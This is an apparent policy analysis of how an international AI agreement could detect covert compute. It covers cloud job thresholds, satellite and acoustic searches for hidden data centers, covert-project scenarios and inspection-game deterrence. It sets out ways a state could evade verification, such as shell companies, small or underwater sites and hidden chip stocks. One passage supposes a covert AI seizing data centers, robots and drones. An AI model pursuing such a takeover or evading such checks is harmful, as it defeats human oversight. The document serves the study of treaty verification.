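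In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first sorts jobs by comparing each one with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, or the parts of a training run split into several jobs would escape notice. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a limit of 10²⁶.

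The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. Jobs that run one after another count together, as do simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined number of operations or speed is too high, the customer is due for an inspection.

Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch every form of splitting they list unless the parts can be trained almost independently. They reasoned through scenarios and ran no experiment, so they have no measured rate of missed jobs or false alarms. They also note that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training.

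A customer can disguise a training job by adding fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. A provider that adds up the chips and hours a customer reserves will therefore still see a large job, even if it doesn't look like training.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they record the necessary measurements, know who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator. It also assumes that the developer needs the model within about 18 months.

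The assumption about the number of providers already looks doubtful. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware when it planned the ByteDance cluster, yet that cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A regulator would have to cover small companies too, because a single purchase can make them important. The method also relies on honest providers, and if Megaspeed did divert chips, its own records would have been an unreliable way to detect it.

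Customer identity is just as important, because the method adds up jobs by customer. Two shell companies with no visible connection would look like two customers. Sharing records among providers helps only if someone can tell that the accounts belong to the same customer.

Seferis and Fist want to force an evader to spend at least three years on training, by which point other developers would have moved well ahead. That assumption suits a competitive market better than a treaty. If an agreement had stopped those developers from advancing, a model that took three years to train could still be the most capable in the world.

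False alarms would also be more common under a strict treaty. To stop anyone from reaching 10²⁶ operations in less than three or four years, the method would have to flag any customer using about 800 to 1,100 H100s at full speed. If each customer rented 1,000 of King's 9 million H100e, there would be 9,000 customers to check. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and they expect few customers to be large enough to be a concern.

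With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to examine single jobs as small as 10²² operations to keep the same margin. Ten H100s can run a job of that size in a month. Many universities and small companies run such jobs, so inspectors would need something other than size to decide which ones to examine.

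## Searching for undeclared data centers

Chips that appear in no shipping record or cloud bill still need a building, electricity and cooling, so inspectors can search for the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten verification methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, that country's approval, or special rules for advanced hardware.

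If a country doesn't cooperate, satellite images are the natural place to start, because satellites don't need anyone's permission. Aircraft show more detail but need access to the country's airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and inspectors need the utility's help to read electricity records. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

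### How the signs fade with size

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center that draws more power also needs more cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of four sizes, using a rate of 1 MW per 1,000 H100e. The first row of the table extends their figures for 10,000 H100e.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling | Sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
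| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | The largest cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | An array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

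A facility with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, which is small for a building with large cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100e has no cooling towers, because they only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. It uses chillers instead, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at many hospitals and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

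Steady power use is also an ambiguous sign of a data center. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, and some draw up to 500 MW. Even a steady load of 100 MW therefore doesn't show that a site is running AI chips.

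Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which Pilz and Heim thought was probably an undercount. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 MW. An inspector looking for undeclared data centers as small as 0.1 MW would have to sort through many more ordinary data centers, as well as all the other businesses with similar power bills.

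Small sites also employ fewer people and buy less equipment, so there are fewer witnesses and invoices. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power used by the computers). If that rate holds for small sites, one with 10,000 H100e would cost around $380 million, more than the entire scheme alleged against Greg Lui. A site with 100 H100e would cost about $4 million, which is much easier to miss in financial records.

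All of these signs depend more on a site's electrical power and physical size than on its computing power, so the smallest cluster that inspectors can find, measured in H100e, depends on the chips inside it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million H100e and 824 MW. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's efficiency and about 12,400 at Abilene's. A search that can find sites down to 10 MW would detect smaller clusters of Huawei chips than of Nvidia chips, and the sites it misses could hold more computing power as both companies' chips become more efficient.

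### The test behind the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect unconcealed facilities above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single piece of research, a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to sort satellite images into data centers and other sites. It found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW and the smallest of which was a university cluster.

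With only four sites, a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, so the perfect score on those is also hard to interpret. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14% of large sites would still have a 5% chance of finding them all.

The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, and the detection rate means little without one, because a program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the real ones.

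More importantly, their estimate assumes that nobody was trying to hide the sites. They think that 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. But intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they might find unconcealed sites well below 10 MW. The 10 MW figure describes what one public program could do with ordinary data centers, so a treaty regime could do better or worse.

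Even if the limit is right, it is too high for the strictest proposed training cap, because 10,000 H100s would reach that cap in about three days.

### Epoch AI's catalog

Epoch AI has spent more than a year locating AI data centers from public sources. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e that vendors had delivered by then. Koopmanschap and Barten take their 15% from this publication and apply it to their later total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 16, 2026, its catalog covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute. On November 6, Epoch AI put the share at 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

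The share of compute without a known location has fallen, but the quantity probably hasn't. If the world now has about 40 million H100e, the 55% still without a known location is 22 million, more than the entire stock when Koopmanschap and Barten did their calculation. The interval around Epoch AI's estimate would put the unlocated quantity between 9 million and 28 million.

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a news story, a company announcement or social media. Its researchers then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Construction permits often give the address and the number of generators. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings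 because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

The images also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. Where it had another figure for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The estimates depend on identifying the equipment correctly. An early estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 GW because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

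Satellite images can also show whether a data center is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building to be operational in August 2026 because the structure was complete and the image showed traces of movement in some of the cooling fans. So outsiders can assess a Chinese site of almost 100,000 H100e without visiting it. But the estimate of the site's capacity relied partly on disclosures by Huawei, which a covert project wouldn't make.

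It is unclear how many sites Epoch AI would have found without leads. It has found some by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers that its researchers noticed while studying a Meta site in the same business park. A better test would be a blind trial in which analysts search images of a region without using news stories or permits, and the organizers already know where all the region's data centers are.

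The 45% isn't a detection probability either. Epoch AI focuses on large sites, mostly those that opened in 2024 or later, so it may not have looked for many of the others. The 96 sites it now covers average 157 MW of IT power, more than fifteen times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. The catalog therefore provides little information about sites near that limit.

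Cooling equipment is the most useful visible feature, but even some large sites have none that is obvious. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. Until then, a search for cooling equipment alone could miss an ordinary commercial data center well above 10 MW.

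Satellite images are also useful for checking declared sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two data centers, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, with what the companies had announced. It found inconsistencies and concluded that announcements and permits aren't reliable enough on their own. Treaty inspectors could similarly compare images with declarations to see whether a site had grown without notice.

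### False alarms

Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could hold a covert data center, and one of them does. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 buildings by mistake, plus the one with the data center if it didn't miss it. If the treaty allowed 50 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 20 years to visit every flagged building.

Koopmanschap and Barten's clue about cooling towers may fit too many buildings to be useful. If 3% of smaller commercial buildings have a cooling tower, then 3,000 out of 100,000 such buildings would have one. An array that can remove 10 MW of heat must be much rarer than a single tower, but inspectors would need to know how much rarer to tell whether the clue narrows the search enough.

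Requiring a second sign shortens the list. If inspectors could also check power records, again with a 1% false-alarm rate and with errors unrelated to those of the first test, both tests would flag only about ten innocent buildings. But inspectors would also miss the real site more often. If each test flags 90% of real sites, both tests will flag 81%. A building flagged by both would have only about a 7% chance of being the covert data center, but ten or eleven buildings are few enough to inspect.

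In practice the errors would be correlated. A chemical plant with large cooling towers also tends to draw a lot of power around the clock, so it could trigger both alarms. More than ten false positives would probably remain, and inspectors would need another kind of evidence to rule them out.

The problem gets worse as the sites get smaller, because there are more buildings to consider and the classifier has less evidence to use. With a million candidates, a 1% false-alarm rate means wrongly flagging about 10,000 buildings. Even if a program could recognize some data centers of 1,000 H100e, inspectors might not be able to act on its results.

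### Combining independent methods

Inspectors can also use several methods so that each has a chance of finding what the others miss. If one method has a probability *p*₁ of finding a covert site and another has a probability *p*₂, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of finding the site and whistleblowers have a 50% chance of exposing it. If the two methods are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. A third independent method with a 50% chance would raise that to 90%. But a regime that acts on a signal from any one method will also act on false alarms from all of them.

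Baker and colleagues propose a verification regime in their RAND paper with six largely independent layers, so a cheater who found a flaw in one would still have to get past the others. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. But inspectors can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, so detecting an undeclared data center would depend mostly on the layers that rely on people, plus satellites and other intelligence.

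These methods may also fail together. Strict secrecy around a military site can keep inspectors out, discourage workers from talking and keep purchases out of public records. Suppose there is a 30% chance that secrecy is tight enough to defeat every method, while satellites and whistleblowers still have overall chances of 60% and 50% of revealing the site. If the methods are otherwise independent, the combined chance of detection is 67% instead of 80%. A third method with an overall chance of 50% raises it only to 69%, and adding more methods could never raise it above 70%.

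Some detection methods are correlated even when nobody is hiding anything. The cooling equipment visible in satellite images and the power that utilities record both depend on how much electricity the chips use, so both signals weaken as a site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless treat satellite images and power records as independent, although they are right that a building with an ordinary exterior can still have an unusual power bill. A whistleblower who knows what a building is for could expose a small site as easily as a large one, but a small site has fewer people who might come forward.

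### Underwater data centers

Satellites would have little chance of spotting a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether 100,000 H100e could train a model there undetected. They conclude that a rich and determined state could probably do it, but that hiding a data center on land would be much easier. They relied on published figures and rough calculations, and did no tests at sea.

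Existing underwater data centers are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's largest, which operated off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, had 864 servers, no graphics chips and a power draw of 240 kW. Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, 50% more than Koopmanschap and Barten's rule implies. About 625 of Microsoft's capsules would draw that much power. Teague and colleagues assume that a state would build larger capsules of 2 MW each, so it would need 75 to 100 of them for 150 to 200 MW.

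Power and cooling wouldn't be the main difficulty. Undersea cables already carry several times that much electricity, and seawater removes heat efficiently. An early Microsoft prototype used only 3% of its power for cooling.

Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common fixes require someone to unplug a connector or clean an optical fiber. Teague and colleagues note that Microsoft's underwater servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land, but they don't expect the same improvement for optical connections. Spare equipment could replace some of the repairs, but it would be expensive and take a lot of time.

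The cluster would be difficult to find by its heat. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat so much that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of about 0.3 to 0.5°C. In very calm water, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at the surface.

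Sound might work a little better. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels at a distance of one meter, on the scale used for underwater sound. They assume that shallow water reduces this by 15 log₁₀ *r* decibels at a distance of *r* meters, and that a sensor can pick out a hum of about 75 decibels. For a source in the middle of the range, the greatest distance is then given by

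137 − 15 log₁₀ *r* = 75

which gives *r* ≈ 14 km. Because the estimate of the source is so uncertain and the seabed absorbs some of the sound, Teague and colleagues use a working range of 5 to 20 km. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 km from its coast, so the sensors would usually have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, which means that inspectors would probably need a sonar survey to confirm what they had heard.

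Satellites can observe the work needed to install an undersea cluster, even though they can't detect a capsule 35 meters down. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster would need. The capsules require the same kind of steel hulls as submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build at full size. Shipyards are visible from above, commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect ships that have stopped broadcasting. Teague and colleagues therefore think detection is most likely during construction. A cluster finished before monitoring began couldn't be detected this way, though frequent repair visits might still reveal it.

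If Teague and colleagues are right, inspectors should focus mostly on land, where staff can repair chips easily and construction attracts less notice. The comparison is a judgment, since they didn't estimate the probability of detection for either option.

### Training across many small sites

Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips partly because a project that trains one model across many small sites could escape a search for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list training methods that need little communication between chips among the developments that will make limits harder to enforce. They don't estimate how much computing power such methods waste, which greatly affects how much hardware a project would need. To do the work of 100,000 H100e, a project would need 125,000 if slow connections cut its output by 20%, and 500,000 if they cut it by 80%.

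Each extra site also gives inspectors another chance of detection, just as each extra check of a chip list does. With 100 independent sites of 1,000 H100e each, a 1% chance of detecting each site gives a 63% chance of finding at least one. That rises to 90% if the chance per site is 2.3%, and falls to about 10% if it is 0.1%. The sites of a single project would probably share the same security and kind of building, so the true chance could be much lower than these figures. Finding one site would reveal only 1% of the chips, unless its records or staff led inspectors to the rest.

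Splitting up the chips doesn't reduce the number the project has to obtain. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, 100 MW of computing equipment and buildings would cost about $3.8 billion, whether the project put it in one place or a hundred. Inspectors with good production records would still notice that 100,000 H100e were missing, though they would have much less idea where to look.

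## Models of a secret project under an agreement

A state that plans to cheat can prepare before the agreement begins, when nobody is yet checking where its chips are. The most detailed public attempt to model this is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with a supplement on covert projects. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way). The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict that governments will take it.

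*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the two governments would control the hardware. They would jointly manage the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. Inspectors in the factories would ensure that new chips went to the same data centers. If this works, a covert project can get hardware only by diverting chips before the deal or keeping them out of the first count, and those chips have to last for the whole project.

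### How much a state could hide

The paper estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which would make the interval 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The upper end matches ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China had access to at the end of 2025. Readers discussing the scenario online gave the model's median as 1.5 million H100e, and a reply pointed out that this figure does not account for later detection.

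A median of 1.5 million H100e is 0.75% of 200 million, which is rather high for an interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. The midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale is 0.37%, or about 750,000 H100e. The median would match this midpoint if the world had 400 million H100e when the deal began. At the recent growth rate, the stock would reach that level about nine months into 2029. The distribution could also be skewed.

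Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips and treats the other 1.5% as hidden. The 1.5% figure is just above the top of the 80% interval, so it is close to a worst case rather than the expected outcome.

Even the worst case depends on a capable verifier, because it assumes that the United States makes good decisions throughout while other countries behave as they normally would. The estimate excludes only diversions that would produce unambiguous evidence, so American analysts might be fairly sure that chips were missing and still be unable to prove who had them.

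Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, is about 3% of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, more than twice the model's upper end. This is consistent with the model, since smuggling on that scale has produced plenty of unambiguous evidence, including guilty pleas. But it suggests that the model's range holds only with much better enforcement than the export controls have had.

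The Chinese government could also use chips already smuggled into the country, which Epoch AI estimates make up roughly a third of China's total compute. Taking them over from their current owners would give it more than the 500,000 H100e assumed for the scenario's covert project, without diverting any more chips. But many of them would be old by 2029, and collecting them from dozens of companies would create witnesses.

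Expressing the result as a share of world compute makes the cheater's task look easier than it is. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. If that were still true in 2029, 500,000 H100e would be 0.25% of the world's stock but 2% of China's. A country with more chips could hide the same number by leaving a smaller fraction of its stock out of its declaration, so China has reason to worry about American declarations.

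The absolute numbers depend heavily on the date of the deal. With the 20 million H100e of late 2025, the same shares would have been 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. At recent growth rates, each year of delay multiplies the number of chips in a given share by about 2.5.

### Detection after the deal begins

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, a third of the reported median. In one version, the project is beneath a hydroelectric dam, which could presumably provide water for cooling and supply electricity without a utility company. The chips would draw about 500 MW at the H100's efficiency, though 2029 chips should need less.

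The public replies don't derive the 500,000 from the 1.5 million, but the chance of later detection is a good reason to use a lower figure. Suppose a state is equally likely to have hidden 500,000, 1.5 million or 4.5 million H100e, and that inspectors have a 5%, 15% or 45% chance per year of finding a project of each size. After five years, the chances that the project is still secret are 77%, 44% and 5%. If it is still secret, there is a 61% chance that it is the smallest one. These detection rates are invented, but any regime that finds large projects more easily makes an undiscovered project more likely to be small.

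The authors expect detection to improve over time. One of them wrote that by 2040 in the scenario, both sides are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing their owners' secrets. He thought a project with 500,000 H100e would very probably be discovered even without these tools, but he was less sure of that. Lie detection good enough to settle a dispute between governments doesn't exist today, so a treaty signed soon couldn't rely on it.

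One author also put the chance that such a project would produce AI matching top human experts before 2040, still undetected, at around 10%. He thought the agreement was about 50% likely to collapse or badly degrade by then. On these numbers, the agreement falling apart is a bigger concern for a negotiator than a secret project succeeding under it. The two risks are connected, though, because a government that suspects a secret project has a reason to leave the agreement.

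### Why the project would be slow

In the covert branch, the project reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043. One reader was baffled that this would take more than a decade after the deal takes full effect in early 2030, since an unrestrained race at that point would have produced superintelligence in roughly a year.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives the number that matters most here. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, writes that the team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that progress speeds up. If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with *c* times less compute is slower by a factor of

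*c*^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ *c*^0.78

According to another reply, the covert project had about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The formula then gives a slowdown factor of 14, so a year of work would take about 14 years, which roughly matches the date in the scenario. That date may come from a different calculation, but this one mostly resolves the reader's puzzle.

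The uncertainty in the factor of six matters a lot over such a long period. With Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8, the same project would take 6 to 22 years. If it took 6 years, it would finish in about 2036, four years before the scenario's governments plan to move on to superintelligence.

Slow progress also gives inspectors more time. If they have an independent 10% chance of finding the project each year, it has a 53% chance of staying secret for 6 years and a 23% chance of staying secret for 14. A smaller project is harder to find in any given year but has to stay hidden for longer, so cutting a project's compute may still help inspectors.

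Chips also fail. One critic of the scenario claimed that most AI chips break after about five years of use, although nobody seems to have published good figures. If 10% failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to about 114,000 after 14 years. The calculation above assumes that the stock stays constant, so in this respect it overestimates the covert project's compute.

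It may also be too harsh because the project might not have to repeat all of the research itself. It could steal the weights of a permitted model (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), or it could train its own model on the permitted model's answers, which is called distillation. Larsen lists both among the open questions. The scenario assumes that the companies quickly become confident they can prevent theft, and he accepts that the plan needs them to do so eventually.

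He also says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing and are still substantially uncertain. Most of their uncertainty about the effect of compute comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The slowdown factor and the project's finishing date both depend on that rate, so the 10% estimate is probably best read as the team's considered opinion.

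### From chips to training runs

Converting chips into operations helps show which agreements a hidden stock could be used to break. An H100 running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 80 chips for a year, 10²⁵ needs about 800, and 10²⁷ needs about 80,000.

The table shows how long hidden stocks of different sizes would take to reach the proposed caps on training operations.

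| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

These times assume that a single training run uses every chip. If a developer used three-quarters of its hardware for experiments and for running finished models, each run would take four times as long. Chips spread over many poorly connected sites would also achieve less than 40% utilization.

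A single site with 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite searches seem to become unreliable, could exceed any cap up to 10²⁶ within a year. Only the loosest cap would hold for that long, and the site would never reach it if the chips do wear out after five years. Ten such sites working together would reach that cap in under ten months. Even a site with 1,000 H100s, whose cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ in less than a year.

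The strictest cap comes from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report those above 10²². A single H100 could reach the reporting threshold in about nine and a half months. A member of the MIRI team guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape the agreement's monitoring, but stressed that nobody knows. Even 10,000 H100e would be more than enough to exceed the cap.

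So MIRI's cap can't depend on inspectors finding every cluster able to break it. It is mainly useful for monitored chips, where a run of 10²⁴ operations would clearly violate it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports this part of the plan, finding that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would involve building special verification hardware and installing it there.

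To guard against hidden chips, MIRI relies on a cap low enough that a project could break it and still be far from building a superintelligence. A run just above 10²⁴ operations is far smaller than those leading companies already carry out, and a covert project would have to go much further to pose the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. How long this margin lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve.

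### Better algorithms

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ operations today. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 79 years to train it. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the requirement would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations after four years, so the site could start then and finish a year later. If the requirement only halved each year, the site could finish in a little over seven years. Both rates are illustrative.

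Projects with the largest stocks gain much less from waiting. With 500,000 H100s, a project could do the original 10²⁸ operations in 19 months, before algorithms had improved much. Progress in algorithms mainly increases the number of sites inspectors must consider, as sites that were once too small become large enough to matter. If compute requirements halve each year, a cap has to fall tenfold about every 3.3 years to block the same model, and the smallest site that inspectors need to find shrinks at the same pace. Astral Codex Ten extends this to the point where ordinary university hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Two governments that don't trust each other could then no longer rely on an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

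Plan A deliberately makes part of this problem worse by requiring companies to publish all their AI research. The requirement is meant to stop anyone from gaining a secret lead, but it also lets a covert project read the research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes an episode in which companies come close to a method that lets an AI keep learning on the job from little data. The method would be very valuable commercially and would greatly help any covert project.

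The paper proposes steering permitted progress toward using more computing power and away from better algorithms, since algorithms spread to covert projects and chips don't. It adds that some improvements are hard to copy from a publication, such as large collections of training exercises, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale.

MIRI would restrict the research itself. On monitored chips, any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods from an approved list, which would make it hard to test new ideas at scale. But early research cited by the MIRI team found that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, the equivalent of two standard servers. Controls on chips could hardly prevent such discoveries, though researchers would still have to prove many of them in much larger runs.

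Some readers of *AI 2040* fear a sudden jump more than steady improvement. One of them argued that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, so a covert project that discovered a brain-like method could run over a million minds at once. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write such a program. A defender of the model replied that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that projects with far less hardware than the leaders have rarely made breakthroughs of this kind. That is a fair reason to think such a jump unlikely, but a model based on past trends can't show how unlikely it is.

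### When declared compute is capped

According to the Plan A scenario, a small hidden share of compute would confer little advantage. About half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 has a two-hundredth of the permitted research compute. It falls further behind as factories add to the declared stock. Both governments also already have permitted AI systems at the level of top human experts, and the project's AI would have to compete with them.

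Under a halt, the same 500,000 H100e would face almost no competition. If the agreement bans everything above 10²⁴ operations, the hidden stock could perform about 6,000 times that many operations in a year, and permitted developers couldn't respond without breaking the agreement themselves. One of the scenario's authors has described a case where governments dismantle the chip industry. By 2040, a project with 100,000 chips might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiators were still arguing about how to restart. He didn't think the outcome was obvious.

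The reader who had proposed dismantling the industry replied that Plan A is the more vulnerable of the two, because a covert AI smarter than the permitted ones could try to take over the huge declared data centers and the robots and drones of a highly automated economy. In a world with few chips and robots, it would have to build its own factories first, and other governments would notice. He also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would expose a project with 100,000 chips, and that both governments would expect an attack on such a project and so never start one. Another reader doubted that fear of AI would be enough, since each side could still gain power by secretly building something a little stronger than the agreement allows.

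More declared compute carries a different risk. Larsen cites Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips in Plan A "dry tinder" because companies or governments could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. Larsen suggests a variant that limits compute instead of algorithms, which he says would be easier to enforce. This would leave fewer declared chips to divert, but any given hidden stock would be a larger share of the world's compute.

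The argument that a small share is harmless therefore holds only while the permitted systems stay well ahead of what the hidden chips could produce. Under a long halt, governments wouldn't know whether that was still true. One suggestion is for the treaty body to run a closely supervised project, with only as many chips as it thinks a cheater might have, to learn how far a covert project could have got. The MIRI team member who discusses this idea is torn about it. The project would resemble the tests in which companies hire people to break into their own systems, but if it succeeded, the treaty body would have built the kind of AI it was set up to prevent.

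## How a chance of detection deters cheating

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviets offered to allow three inspections a year on their territory, and the Americans asked for seven. The inspections mattered because an underground explosion sometimes looked like an earthquake on a seismograph.

The two sides had started further apart. In August 1960 the Soviet Union answered a US suggestion of 20 inspections with a proposal of three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. By late 1962 they disagreed about what the United States had offered. Soviet officials thought the chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and pointed out that there had been no interpreter at the conversations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print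 Volume VII*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, maintained that more than three would amount to spying. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer of three, and the treaty the two countries signed in August did not cover underground tests.

Neither government had calculated how many inspections would be enough. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defense policy, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The US government did argue on technical grounds that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. But in March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that better seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

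An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited means and a party who decides whether to cheat. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) was probably the first in the open literature, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). It models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of this work and now also covers auditing, insurance and pollution control.

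### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a state gains *g* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *b* if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the detection probability is *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pb*

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, so *g* must be no more than *p*(*g* + *b*). Dividing gives the deterrence condition:

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *b*)

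Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the chance that inspectors miss a violation. Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters:

| Gain and penalty | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| The penalty is four times the gain (*b* = 4*g*) | 20% |
| The penalty equals the gain (*b* = *g*) | 50% |
| The gain is ten times the penalty (*g* = 10*b*) | 91% |

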